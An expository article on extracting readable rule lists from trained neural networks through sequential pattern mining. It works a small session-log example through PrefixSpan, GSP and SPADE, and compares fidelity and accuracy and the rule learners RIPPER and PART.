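# Extracting symbolic rules from a trained neural model with sequential pattern mining, and how faithful such rules are

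## What it means to extract rules from a trained model

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network with if-then statements that a person can read. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and reports a burst of papers in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival as interpretability became a concern again. Most of this work deals with models whose input is a fixed set of attributes, such as a person's age and salary. A smaller branch deals with models that take sequences, such as sentences, event logs, or the successive actions of a software agent. For these models, sequential pattern mining can supply the "if" part of a rule. This family of algorithms from database research finds items that often occur in the same order.

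### A function without readable parts

A trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers encoding an input and computes another list of numbers. A fixed procedure turns those into an output, usually by picking the class with the highest score. The network is built from layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the labels in a set of examples, without anyone choosing what each weight represents.

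Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to work through by hand. It has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 9. Three rules describe it exactly:

- if x1 and x2 and x3, then yes
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then yes
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then yes

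In every other case the output is "no". Even in this toy example, a single weight is a poor guide to an input's effect. When x1 is off, x2 makes no difference despite its weight of 4, because the remaining weights add up to at most 8.

Real networks are harder to interpret. Craven counted hundreds or thousands of weights in a typical network of 1996, and current language models have billions. The hidden layers, which sit between input and output, let the effect of one input depend on the others, so the same input can push the output up in one context and down in another. The hidden units also rarely match concepts that a person would name, because a meaningful feature tends to be spread over many units and each unit contributes to many features. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), who survey 132 extraction methods in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*,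 similarly say that a single number in such a distributed representation means almost nothing apart from its neighbours.

### Rules, rule lists and trees

A rule pairs a condition on the input with an output. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) use the example "if the weather is sunny and the wind speed is low, then play tennis" in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*.

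One rule seldom covers every input. A rule list is a series of rules that one tries in order, with a default output at the end for inputs that match none of them. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, extracted this one from a network that sorts made-up personal records into two groups:

1. If salary is under 100,000, commission is zero and age is at most 40, then Group A.
2. If salary is at least 25,000, commission is above zero and age is at least 60, then Group A.
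3. If salary is under 125,000, commission is zero and age is between 40 and 60, then Group A.
4. If salary is at least 50,000 but under 100,000 and age is under 40, then Group A.
5. Otherwise, Group B.

The order of the rules does not matter in this list because all four conditions lead to Group A. It would matter if two rules with different outputs could match the same record. The list is readable but longer than it needs to be. Rule 1 is redundant because only people who earn 75,000 or more have zero commission in these data, so anyone who matches rule 1 also matches rule 3 or rule 4.

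A decision tree arranges the tests as branches. In the tennis example, the root tests whether it is sunny. If it is not, the decision is to stay at home. If it is, the tree tests the wind, and the decision is to play if the wind is low and to stay at home otherwise. Each path from the root to an end point is an if-then rule, and the rules never conflict because each input follows only one path.

### Two aims that pull apart

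Fidelity is how often the rules give the same output as the model on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how often an output matches the true label. The two conflict when the model makes a mistake, because a rule that reproduces the model's output on that input also gets the label wrong.

Lu and colleagues trained another network on a harder labelling scheme, in which education counts along with age and salary. After they simplified the network, it labelled 92.9 percent of test records correctly. One of the five rules they extracted puts everyone under 60 with an education level of 0 or 1 and a salary from 50,000 up to 75,000 in Group A. The labelling scheme, however, puts a 50-year-old with education level 0 and a salary of 60,000 in Group B, because at that age and education Group A starts at 75,000. The rule matched 46 of 1,000 test records, and 8 of those belonged in Group B. Lu and colleagues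 attribute these errors to the network, which had not learned the scheme perfectly.

Adding an exception to that rule for people between 40 and 60 with education level 0 would make the list more accurate, but it would also hide a mistake that the network makes. Without the exception, the list describes the network correctly, including the wrong labels it gives these people.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, turned this into a general argument. When a two-class network misclassifies an input, the rules must either repeat the error, which lowers their accuracy, or give the true label, which lowers their fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity can therefore be no more accurate than the network. Zhou concluded that the field had confused two projects. Rule extraction *using* neural networks treats the network as a step towards a readable predictor that does the task well, so the rules should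 be judged on accuracy rather than fidelity. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand the network, so fidelity matters and accuracy does not. Many researchers had observed that extracted rules can generalise better than the network they came from. This is useful to someone who wants a predictor, but it is a defect for someone studying how the network behaves, because rules that avoid the network's mistakes cannot reveal them.

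Zhou took the first project to be the main one, but anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model already in use will put the second first. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, agrees with Zhou that no coherent compromise exists, and argues that the conflict gets sharper when the model acts over time. In one of his examples, he and his colleagues fitted decision trees to car-driving controllers. The largest trees matched the controllers on more than 99.9 percent of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. A small disagreement can take the car into situations that the original controller never reached, and agreement measured on the controller's own data does not cover those situations.

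### Three routes to the rules

The terms for comparing methods come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. They proposed five criteria: the form of the rules, how much of the network's internals the method uses, whether it needs a special architecture or training regime, the quality of the rules, and how much computation the method needs. They divided quality into fidelity, accuracy, consistency (rules from separate training runs classify the same inputs alike) and comprehensibility, which researchers usually measure by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Zhou's proposal amounts to dropping either fidelity or accuracy from this list, depending on the aim.

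Extraction methods fall into three groups, according to how far they look inside the network. *Decompositional* methods, such as NeuroRule, extract rules from individual units and then combine them. For the age-and-salary list above, Lu and colleagues started with a network of 386 links and trained it with a penalty that drives unneeded weights towards zero. They then removed links and retrained as long as accuracy on the training data stayed above 90 percent, which left 17 links. They grouped the activation values of each of the three remaining hidden units into a few clusters, which left 18 combinations to tabulate. From the table they wrote rules from hidden units to outputs, then wrote rules from inputs to hidden units and substituted one set into the other. NeuroRule produced four rules and a default, while C4.5rules, a standard program that learns rules directly from examples, produced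 18 rules on the same data.

The rules describe the pruned network, which has 17 links. Lu and colleagues note that the unpruned network was more accurate, so the two behave differently on some inputs, and rules that are faithful to the pruned network are not necessarily faithful to the original. Some decompositional methods avoid this problem. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022), for example, converts a network into a rule list that gives the same output on every input. But all decompositional methods need access to the weights, and the number of input combinations grows quickly. A unit with 20 yes/no inputs has about a million.

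*Pedagogical* methods treat the model as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. The best-known early example is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. In ordinary tree learning, each test splits the examples, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few of them. TREPAN was built to fix this by generating as many new inputs as it needs and labelling them with the network. At each branching point, it generates random inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far, drawing feature values according to their frequencies in the training data. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing a test. It first expands the tree at points that many inputs reach and where the tree often disagrees with the network. Its tests can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which suits networks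 well. For instance, Craven's toy network reduces to "x1, and at least two of x2, x3 and not-x5".

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks, limiting each tree to 15 tests. For comparison, they ran C4.5, the tree-learning program behind C4.5rules, on the data alone.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
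| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than C4.5 on every task, though on promoters (the DNA sites where the copying of a gene begins) the difference was not statistically significant. They are less consistent at matching the network's outputs. On promoters, the tree agrees with the true label more often than with the network, and it predicts the network's output incorrectly about one time in seven. The accuracy figures do not show this error rate.

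*Eclectic* methods combine the two approaches. They examine the units inside the network but produce rules that map inputs directly to outputs. For example, an analyst might use the weights to discard inputs with little influence and then query the model about the rest.

Extraction by sequence mining is pedagogical, meaning that it needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a model whose weights are secret or too numerous to trace. As with other pedagogical methods, agreement between the rules and the model on the tested inputs does not guarantee agreement on others.

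### Why order matters

NeuroRule and TREPAN both take records with named fields, so one could shuffle the columns before training without losing anything. In a sequence, order affects meaning. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words but express opposite verdicts. In a company's payment log, an approval before the invoice check means something different from one after it. A coding agent that edits a file and then runs the tests has checked its work, but one that runs the tests before editing has not. A rule built from unordered features, such as "the text contains *not*, *good* and *bad*", cannot separate the cases in any of these pairs, however well one chooses the features.

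A sequential pattern consists of items that occur in a given order, with or without other items between them. For example, "*not*, later *good*" matches "not good", "not very good" and "not what I would call good". The pattern still matches if a word is added at the start of the sentence, whereas a rule based on a fixed position, such as "the second word is *not*", no longer does. However, a sequential pattern can also match too much, as in "I did not expect it to be this good", so a rule built on it may fail on sentences that contain the pattern.

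Researchers noticed early that sequences needed separate treatment. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) observed that most techniques until then had dealt with feedforward networks, which process each input without memory of earlier ones. For recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, the main alternative was to extract a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with an arrow for each symbol that might come next. Zhou notes that Tickle and colleagues put these methods in a separate category, "compositional".

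Individual patterns of words or events are easier to read, but there are far too many to list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs, nearly all of which never occur. Mining algorithms keep the search manageable by looking only for patterns that appear in a minimum share of real sequences. Using real sequences also avoids a problem with TREPAN's invented inputs. Words drawn independently of one another seldom make a sentence, and a model's output on gibberish is weak evidence of its output on prose.

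### The procedure, step by step

1. Run the model on many sequences and record its output for each, leaving the true labels aside.
2. Mine the sequences for ordered patterns that are frequent and that tend to accompany a particular output.
3. Select among the resulting rules, put them in order, and add a default, so that the list gives an output for every sequence.
4. Change the inputs, for instance by removing or reordering the items of a pattern, to find out whether the model relies on the pattern or whether the two merely occur together.
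5. Measure fidelity on sequences that played no part in the mining, and look for cases where the rules match the model's outputs but not its reasons.
6. If the aim is to pass the behaviour on, use the rules to generate or label training data for another model. The original model is then the teacher and the new one the student.

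## Collecting the model's answers and mining frequent sequences

The first step produces a table that pairs each sequence with the model's output for it. The second step finds the ordered patterns that recur in those sequences. Both are easy to do by hand on an invented example. A company has a network that reads the events of a user session and outputs either "alert" or "ok". The events are login (L), failed password (F), password reset (R) and download (D). An analyst runs the network on eight sessions and stores this:

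| Session | Events in order | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F F D | alert |
| 2 | F R D | alert |
| 3 | F D | alert |
| 4 | L F D | alert |
| 5 | L D | ok |
| 6 | D F | ok |
| 7 | L R | ok |
| 8 | L F R D | ok |

The model outputs "alert" when a download comes at some point after a failed password, except in session 8. In that session, a login precedes the failure, a reset follows it, and the model outputs "ok".

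### Outputs, not labels

Many datasets already have a column of true labels, so it is easy to mine that column by mistake instead of the model's outputs. Suppose the company's security team later finds out that session 8 was an attack, so its true label is "alert". "F then D" then goes with an alert in all five sessions in the true labels, but in only four of the five in the model's outputs. An analyst who mines the labels describes the data rather than the model, and misses that the model did not output "alert" for session 8.

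Mining the labels instead of the model's answers causes no error, and the resulting rules usually look sensible. One easy check is to repeat the extraction with a second model that disagrees with the first on many sequences. If the rules are the same, the analyst probably mined the labels.

The analyst also has to pair each stored output with the text or log that the model actually processed. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the software cuts off a long review at that limit, a phrase after the cut cannot have influenced the output, but a miner that works on the full review will still count it. Language models that generate their words partly at random may also give a different answer on a second run, so the analyst can switch off the randomness or store several answers per input.

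### Which sequences to run

Training data is the obvious input to run the model on. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, ran text classifiers on their own training sets to find phrases the classifiers rely on too heavily. They chose this data because earlier experiments suggest that frequent phrases in it are more likely to become such shortcuts. The classifiers were an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), BERT and a BERT variant, all much smaller than current language models.

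The drawback is that a model that closely fits its training data gives almost the same outputs as the labels, so mining the outputs finds almost the same patterns as mining the labels. Zhang and colleagues imagine training data in which every book review is positive and every film review is negative. "This book" then occurs with "positive" in both the labels and the outputs, so the training data cannot show whether the model learned the phrase or the praise around it. A model that learned the phrase may call a new review positive even if it begins "this book is badly written", so testing the model on such a review can show which it learned.

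Fresh data from the same source is therefore a better test of what the model does, and nobody has to label it. But a phrase from the training set may appear in it too rarely to count as frequent.

Generated inputs, like those TREPAN creates, can fill such gaps. With four event types and at most four events per session, only 340 different sessions are possible, and an analyst could query the network on all of them. Text has far too many possible word strings for this. A more practical approach is to alter real sequences, for instance by inserting a login at the start of sessions that lack one. But the generator determines the frequencies in generated data. If half the generated sessions contain a reset, resets will look common even if real users rarely need one. It makes sense to record where each sequence came from and to mine the generated ones separately.

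### Choosing the items

An item is the smallest unit a pattern can contain, and the alphabet is the set of all items. For text, the items are usually tokens. For an event log, they are event types, and for a software agent, they might be categories of action such as "edit a file" or "run the tests".

If the alphabet is too fine, the sessions that support one pattern are split among several. Dividing F into "wrong password" and "expired password" would split the five sessions that contain "F then D" between two patterns, and perhaps neither would be frequent enough to keep. An alphabet that is too coarse hides distinctions that the model makes. If F and R were merged into one "password event", a failure followed by a reset would look the same as two failures, and no rule could express the exception in session 8.

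In *SHREC*, Tonon, Caglayan and colleagues (2024) faced the first problem with commands that Huawei engineers had typed into servers. They dropped unimportant options, deleted commands with syntax errors, and wrote file locations out in full, so that "cat logs/result.log", typed in the folder /data, became "cat /data/logs/result.log". This cleaning suited their purpose of recommending useful commands to other engineers. It would be risky for a model that monitors the raw log, because three mistyped commands in a row might trigger an alert, and rules mined from the cleaned log could not mention them.

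Patterns can also be mined at several levels of detail at once. In *Mining Sequential Patterns*, Srikant and Agrawal let the user supply a taxonomy, so that someone who buys Asimov's *Foundation* and later le Carré's *A Perfect Spy* counts towards both "Asimov, then *A Perfect Spy*" and "science fiction, then le Carré". This produces many more patterns. Broad categories can also mislead when used to describe a model, because a rule about "any verb" may summarise the model's outputs on the verbs in the sample without holding for other verbs.

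### Containment and support

A sequence contains a pattern if the pattern's items appear in it in the same order, possibly with other items between them. Formally, the sequence *s*₁…*s*ₘ contains the pattern *p*₁…*p*ₙ if there are positions *i*₁ < *i*₂ < … < *i*ₙ such that the item at position *i*ₖ is *p*ₖ for every *k*. For example, FRD contains the pattern "F then D", but DF does not. The original definition, which comes from shopping records, lets each step be a set of items bought together. The simpler version is enough for text and most logs because they have one item per step.

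The support of a pattern is the number of sequences that contain it, or their share of the total. Each sequence counts once, however often the pattern occurs in it. The table has seven failed passwords, but the support of F is 6 because two of them are in session 1.

A longer pattern never has more support than its parts, because any sequence that contains the whole pattern also contains each part. For example, "F then D" has support 5, while F has 6 and D has 7. *A Survey of Sequential Pattern Mining* (Fournier-Viger, Lin et al., 2017) describes this property as the basic mechanism for narrowing the search. Once a pattern falls below the minimum support, a miner can skip every pattern that extends it.

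The property holds only when the algorithm counts the sequences that contain a pattern, rather than the pattern's occurrences. In the sequence FDD, F occurs once, but "F then D" matches in two ways. In *SeqRFM*, Zheng, Gan and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier algorithm for analysing customer purchases counted occurrences but still skipped extensions as if the property held. Such an algorithm can discard a short pattern and miss a longer one that passes the threshold.

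A pattern's support does not depend on the model's outputs. The eight sessions would yield the same frequent patterns if the network had output "ok" every time. The analyst uses the outputs only to score the patterns or to split the sequences before mining. Without such a split, one mining run can be reused for several models that take the same inputs.

### PrefixSpan on the eight sessions

PrefixSpan finds all frequent patterns by growing them from left to right. Pei, Han and colleagues (2004), in *Mining Sequential Patterns by Pattern-Growth*, give the full algorithm. With a minimum support of 3, it goes like this:

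1. Count the single events. L is in 4 sessions, F in 6, R in 3 and D in 7. All four are frequent, so each becomes the start of a separate search.
2. For patterns that start with L, take the sessions that contain L and keep only what comes after the first L. Sessions 4, 5, 7 and 8 leave FD, D, R and FRD. In these remainders, F occurs in 2, R in 2 and D in 3. Only D reaches the threshold, which gives "L then D" with support 3. Nothing follows the D in any of them, so this branch ends.
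3. For patterns that start with F, sessions 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 leave FD, RD, D, D, nothing and RD. F occurs in 1, R in 2 and D in 5. This gives "F then D" with support 5, and again nothing follows the D.
4. For patterns that start with R, sessions 2, 7 and 8 leave D, nothing and D. D occurs in only 2, so the branch ends.
5. For patterns that start with D, only session 6 leaves anything, a single F. The search is over.

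| Pattern | Support |
|---|---|
| L | 4 |
| F | 6 |
| R | 3 |
| D | 7 |
| L then D | 3 |
| F then D | 5 |

No pattern of three events is frequent. The sequence that shows the model's exception, LFRD, has support 1. PrefixSpan never reaches it because the algorithm drops "L then F", which has support only 2, along with every longer pattern that begins that way.

Cutting each session at the *first* L or F loses no continuations because it leaves the longest possible remainder. Pei and colleagues call a set of remainders a projected database. Copying every remainder would take a lot of time and space, so when the data fit in memory, their program stores only each remainder's session number and starting position.

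### How GSP, SPADE and DESQ differ

GSP, the algorithm Srikant and Agrawal introduced, scans the data once for each pattern length. After finding the four frequent events, it lists all 16 ordered pairs of them, including repeats such as "F then F", and scans the sessions again to count each pair. Only two pairs are frequent, "L then D" and "F then D". To build a pattern of three events, GSP needs one pair that ends with the event another pair begins with. Both pairs end in D and neither starts with it, so GSP stops.

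Eight of the 16 pairs never occur in the data, and PrefixSpan did not consider them. The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of items. Pei and colleagues calculate that 1,000 frequent items produce about 1.5 million candidates of length two, of which a million are ordered pairs and the rest are pairs of simultaneous items. On 10,000 artificial sequences with a minimum support of 1 percent, PrefixSpan took 6.8 seconds and GSP took almost 13 minutes. They used a 750 MHz computer, so the ratio is more informative than the times.

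SPADE, which Zaki presented in *Efficient Enumeration of Frequent Sequences*, organizes the data by item, storing for each one a list of the sequences and positions where it occurs. F is at positions 1 and 2 of session 1, position 1 of sessions 2 and 3, and position 2 of sessions 4, 6 and 8. To count "F then D", SPADE matches this list with the one for D and keeps the places where a D comes after an F in the same session, which leaves sessions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. It finds longer patterns by matching the lists of shorter ones, so it usually needs to read the database only three times. The lists are also useful for rule extraction because they identify the sessions that contain a pattern, so the analyst can look up the model's outputs for those sessions directly.

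Memory use can determine which method is practical. In *Discovering High-utility Sequential Rules with Increasing Utility Ratio*, Ye, Gan and colleagues (2026) criticise PrefixSpan for using a lot of memory on large databases because it builds a projected database for every frequent prefix. Pei and colleagues had found that PrefixSpan used less memory than its rivals. On one large dataset it used 108 megabytes, while SPADE ran out of memory after using 262 and GSP failed to finish after using 362. Storing positions instead of copies probably explains much of the disagreement.

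*DESQ* (Beedkar and Gemulla, 2016) lets users specify which frequent patterns they want, in a small language similar to the search expressions that programmers use on text. Parentheses mark the items to report, and anything outside them only describes the surroundings. A dot stands for any item, so `(.){3,5}` matches runs of three to five adjacent items. Users can also request adjective-noun pairs, or events that come before an error. DESQ turns the expression into a machine that reads a sequence and outputs the patterns that satisfy the request. One version, DESQ-COUNT, generates these patterns for each sequence and counts them, which works well when the request is narrow. The other, DESQ-DFS, grows patterns as PrefixSpan does and works better for loose requests.

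Fournier-Viger and colleagues point out that every correct miner returns the same set of patterns for the same data, threshold and definition of a pattern. The choice of algorithm affects time and memory but not the rules. If two programs disagree, the analyst should check the definitions first. Pei and colleagues keep patterns whose support is at least the minimum, whereas Srikant and Agrawal, in their problem statement, require support *greater* than the minimum. With a threshold of 3, the stricter definition would remove R and "L then D" from the eight-session results.

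### Limits on gap and length

A maximum gap requires neighbouring items of a pattern to be close together in the sequence. Without one, the first and last words of a 600-word review can form a pattern. Tonon and colleagues used a maximum gap on their command logs because commands that belong to one operation nearly always come close together, so distant combinations tend to be noise. They also used it to shrink the search, which they say can speed up mining by several orders of magnitude.

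Papers define the maximum gap differently. Tonon and colleagues measure the distance between positions, so a maximum gap of 1 means that the items are adjacent. Beedkar and Gemulla count the items in between, so a maximum gap of 1 allows one other item between them. At this setting, "F then D" has support 3 under the first definition and its full support of 5 under the second.

Gap limits also weaken the rule that lets miners skip extensions. If items must be adjacent, session 4 contains "L, F, D" but not "L, D", because F comes between them. A long pattern can therefore be frequent when one of its parts is not. When each step holds one item, Srikant and Agrawal handle this by checking only the parts that remain after removing items from the ends. PrefixSpan needs a change too, because searching only from an item's first occurrence can miss a match. In session 1, FFD, the first F is two places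 before the D and the second is right next to it. A program that searched only from the first F would miss this session, count "F then D" twice instead of three times, and discard the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues used DESQ-COUNT and, although their theory allows gaps, mined only consecutive words. They also set limits on length:

| Dataset | Task | Minimum support | Pattern length | Frequent patterns |
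|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | sentiment of film reviews | 20 | 4–10 | 350 |
| SST-2 | sentiment of single sentences | 100 | 2–10 | 125 |
| MultiRC | judging answers to questions about a text | 200 | 3–10 in the query, 4–10 in the text | 547 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | relevance of documents to climate claims | 200 | 2–10 in each | 272 |

People can read through a few hundred patterns, but the limits also restrict what the rules can express. Mining only adjacent words can find "not good" but cannot find "not" followed later by "good". A minimum pattern length of four excludes even "not good". If a model relies on a combination that these settings exclude, collecting more data will not reveal it.

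### Pattern explosion and closed patterns

A sequence of *q* different items contains 2^*q* − 1 non-empty patterns, since a pattern can include or leave out each item. That is about a million patterns for 20 items and about 10³⁰ for 100. This is a problem in practice when many sequences share a long stretch. If a 20-word disclaimer with no repeated words appears in enough documents to pass the threshold, all of its roughly one million sub-patterns pass too. Agent logs that begin with the same setup commands have the same problem. Removing duplicates and boilerplate before mining is worthwhile, provided the model's stored outputs still refer to the full text.

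A pattern is *closed* if every longer pattern that contains it has lower support. Keeping only closed patterns removes much repetition without losing any support counts. With a minimum support of 2, the eight sessions yield 12 patterns, of which 9 are closed. The other three are "L then F", "F then R" and "R then D". For example, "L then F" and "L then F then D" both occur only in sessions 4 and 8, so keeping the longer pattern is enough.

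*Maximal* patterns are an even smaller set, made up of the frequent patterns that are not contained in any longer frequent pattern. At the same threshold, only "L then R", "L then F then D" and "F then R then D" qualify. Keeping only maximal patterns is too strict for rule extraction, because it discards "F then D", the best short description of the alerts, when a rarer pattern contains it.

Closed patterns can contain items that are irrelevant to the model's answer. "R then D" and "F then R then D" occur in the same two sessions, so the model's outputs for those sessions can't show whether F matters, and the closed set keeps only the longer pattern. A new session with a reset and a download but no failed password would match only the shorter one. An analyst who mines closed patterns should treat the extra items as possibly irrelevant until a test on new inputs shows that they matter.

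### What the threshold costs

The minimum support determines how much of the model's behaviour the miner can find:

| Minimum support | Patterns in total | Newly included |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | L, F, D, FD |
| 3 | 6 | R, LD |
| 2 | 12 | LF, LR, FR, RD, LFD, FRD |
| 1 | 18 | FF, DF, FFD, LFR, LRD, LFRD |

Raising the threshold makes the search faster and the list shorter, but it also leaves out rare patterns. A small percentage can still be a large number of sessions. With a threshold of 1 percent and 100,000 sessions, a pattern must occur in 1,000 of them, so an exception that occurs in 900 is lost, though 900 cases are plenty to establish it. The problem is worst for rare outputs. If the model outputs "alert" for 0.5 percent of sessions, even a pattern found in every alert and nowhere else falls below 1 percent. Mining the alerts and the other sessions separately, each with its own threshold,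 solves this problem.

Lowering the support threshold makes mining slower. In one test by Pei and colleagues with 200,000 artificial sequences, a minimum support of 0.25 percent produced more than 4 million patterns. PrefixSpan needed about an hour, and the other three algorithms could not finish. A more serious problem is that the evidence for each pattern gets weaker. At support 1, the patterns LFR, LRD and LFRD all occur only in session 8 and all go with "ok", so we cannot tell from the data which of them is responsible for that output. FFD also occurs only once, with "alert", but the second failure is irrelevant because FD alone produces an alert too. Among thousands of patterns this rare, many will fit an output perfectly by chance.

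A threshold of 2 keeps LFD and FRD. Each occurs in one session with an alert and in session 8, which has none, so neither a login before the failure nor a reset after it is enough to prevent an alert. An analyst who notices this can run the model on more sessions that have both. If twenty such sessions contain L, F, R and D in that order, the support of LFRD rises to 21 and passes the original threshold. This support no longer measures how common the pattern is among real users, but the analyst can now judge the exception by 21 outputs instead of one.

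## Turning patterns into a readable rule list

A frequent pattern becomes a candidate rule once the analyst pairs it with one of the model's outputs. Five of the eight sessions contain "F then D", and the network outputs "alert" for four of them, so one candidate is "if a session contains F then D, alert". Real data produces hundreds or thousands of candidates, so the analyst has to score them, choose a few, and put them in order.

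### Scoring a pattern against the output

The simplest score is confidence, the share of the sequences containing a pattern for which the model gives the rule's output:

confidence(*p* → *y*) = *n*(*p*, *y*) / *n*(*p*)

Here *n*(*p*) is the number of sequences that contain the pattern *p*, and *n*(*p*, *y*) is the number of those for which the model outputs *y*. "F then D" predicts "alert" with confidence 4/5. A rule that requires F and D in any order has confidence 4/6, because it also matches session 6, where the download comes first and the network outputs "ok".

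Confidence does not account for how common an output is. If a network outputs "ok" for 95 percent of sessions, a pattern unrelated to the output still predicts "ok" with a confidence of about 0.95. Confidence is also the same for a pattern that occurs once and is right as for one that occurs a thousand times and is always right.

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Zhang and colleagues use in DISCO, removes the first problem and reduces the second:

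NPMI(*p*, *y*) = log[ *P*(*p*, *y*) / (*P*(*p*) × *P*(*y*)) ] / −log *P*(*p*, *y*)

*P*(*p*) is the share of sequences that contain the pattern, *P*(*y*) the share for which the model outputs *y*, and *P*(*p*, *y*) the share with both. The fraction in square brackets compares how often the pattern and the output occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Dividing by −log *P*(*p*, *y*) keeps the score between −1, when they never occur together, and 1, when neither occurs without the other. A score of 0 means they are unrelated. For "F then D" and "alert", the shares are 5/8, 4/8 and 4/8, so the fraction is 1.6. Its base-2 logarithm is 0.68, and dividing by −log₂(4/8), which is 1, gives a score of 0.68.

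| Pattern | Output | Confidence | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F then D | alert | 4/5 | 0.68 |
| L then R | ok | 2/2 | 0.50 |
| F and D in any order | alert | 4/6 | 0.42 |
| F then F then D | alert | 1/1 | 0.33 |
| L then D | ok | 2/3 | 0.21 |

"L then R" and "F then F then D" have perfect confidence, but their NPMI is lower than that of "F then D" because they cover fewer of the sessions with the output they predict.

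A pattern can score well by chance. If the outputs were unrelated to the events, a pattern found in five of the eight sessions would still include all four alerts about 7 percent of the time. An analyst who tries hundreds of patterns on so little data will find many that score this well by luck.

### Putting the rules in order

Suppose the analyst keeps the two best candidates and sorts them by confidence:

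1. If L then R, ok.
2. If F then D, alert.
3. Otherwise, ok.

This list reproduces all eight outputs. Sorting by NPMI puts "F then D" first, where it matches session 8 and predicts the wrong output. "L then R" then applies only to session 7, where the default would have been right anyway. The reordered list agrees with the network on seven of the eight sessions.

The second rule in the list means "F then D, and not L then R", although its line shows only "F then D". Its confidence rises from 4/5 to 4/4 because rule 1 has already matched session 8. A long list can be hard to read even when each rule is short, because the fiftieth rule applies only when the 49 before it have failed to match.

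One remedy is to write a separate list for each output, as Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) did in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* for a network that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics. Every rule in a list then leads to the same output, so the order of the rules no longer matters. However, a text may match rules in more than one list, or in none.

### RIPPER and PART

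Sorting patterns by score evaluates each one separately, whereas a rule learner takes account of the rules it has already chosen. To use a rule learner, the analyst makes a table with a row for each sequence, a column for each mined pattern showing whether the sequence contains it, and a final column for the model's output. Rule learners designed for ordinary records can work on this table because the patterns already capture the order of the items. The rules they produce can also require a pattern to be absent.

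RIPPER, from Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, builds a list as follows:

1. Start with the rarest output. Split the sequences at random, with two thirds for growing a rule and one third for pruning it.
2. Grow a rule by adding the most informative condition, then the next, until the rule matches no growing sequence with another output.
3. Delete conditions from the end of the rule if this raises (*p* − *n*)/(*p* + *n*) on the pruning sequences, where *p* counts the matches with the right output and *n* the matches with a wrong one.
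4. Remove the sequences that the rule matches and grow another rule from the rest.
5. Stop when further rules cost much more to write down than they save in listed errors. Then move to the next rarest output. The most common output becomes the default.

After this, RIPPER goes back over the rules and tries replacing or revising each one.

The pruning score in step 3 equals twice the confidence minus one, so RIPPER favours reliable rules over broad ones. Cohen chose it because an earlier algorithm's score could rank a rule with 2,000 correct matches and 1,000 wrong ones above a rule with 1,000 correct and 1 wrong. RIPPER's running time grows almost in proportion to the number of examples, which matters when an analyst can label as many examples as needed by querying the model.

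RIPPER learns no rules for the most common output because it treats that output as the default. If a network rarely outputs "alert", this works well for explaining what triggers an alert, but not for explaining why the network lets a session pass.

The random split in step 1 can also change the rules. Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER with 50 random seeds and various settings, and the fidelity for a single topic varied with a standard deviation of 10 to 18 percentage points. They also compared the lists that scored within 1 percent of the best. Depending on the topic, these lists shared on average 48 to 90 percent of their rules with the chosen list, yet they classified 93 to 98 percent of the posts the same way. A reader who sees only one list may therefore mistake its words for the network's criteria, even though a list with other words fits about as well.

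Their final lists reached a fidelity of 0.80, with precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.69. When a rule assigned a topic, it nearly always matched the network's, but the rules missed about three in ten of the network's assignments. These scores are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of many runs. The match counts printed beside the electronics rules also add up to the size of the test set and reproduce the reported scores, so the researchers seem to have derived the rules from the same posts they used to test them.

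PART, which Frank and Witten describe in *Generating Accurate Rule Sets Without Global Optimization*, addresses a different weakness. A learner that prunes each rule immediately after growing it can delete a condition that later rules would have made useful. In their example, the rule "if *a*, yes" is wrong for 5 of 35 pruning cases (14 percent), while "always yes" is wrong for 14 of 110 (13 percent). The learner therefore drops the condition and answers "yes" to everything, although two more rules would have isolated a small group of "no" cases.

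PART writes each rule by building part of a decision tree on the remaining examples. It expands the purest branches first and prunes a branch only after exploring everything below it. It turns the leaf that covers the most examples into a rule, discards the tree, removes the covered examples and starts again. Frank and Witten also tried choosing the most accurate leaf instead, but the resulting lists were no more accurate. On 34 standard datasets, PART was significantly more accurate than RIPPER on 14 and significantly less accurate on 6. Because PART favours broad rules, the first few rules in its list tend to account for much of the model's behaviour.

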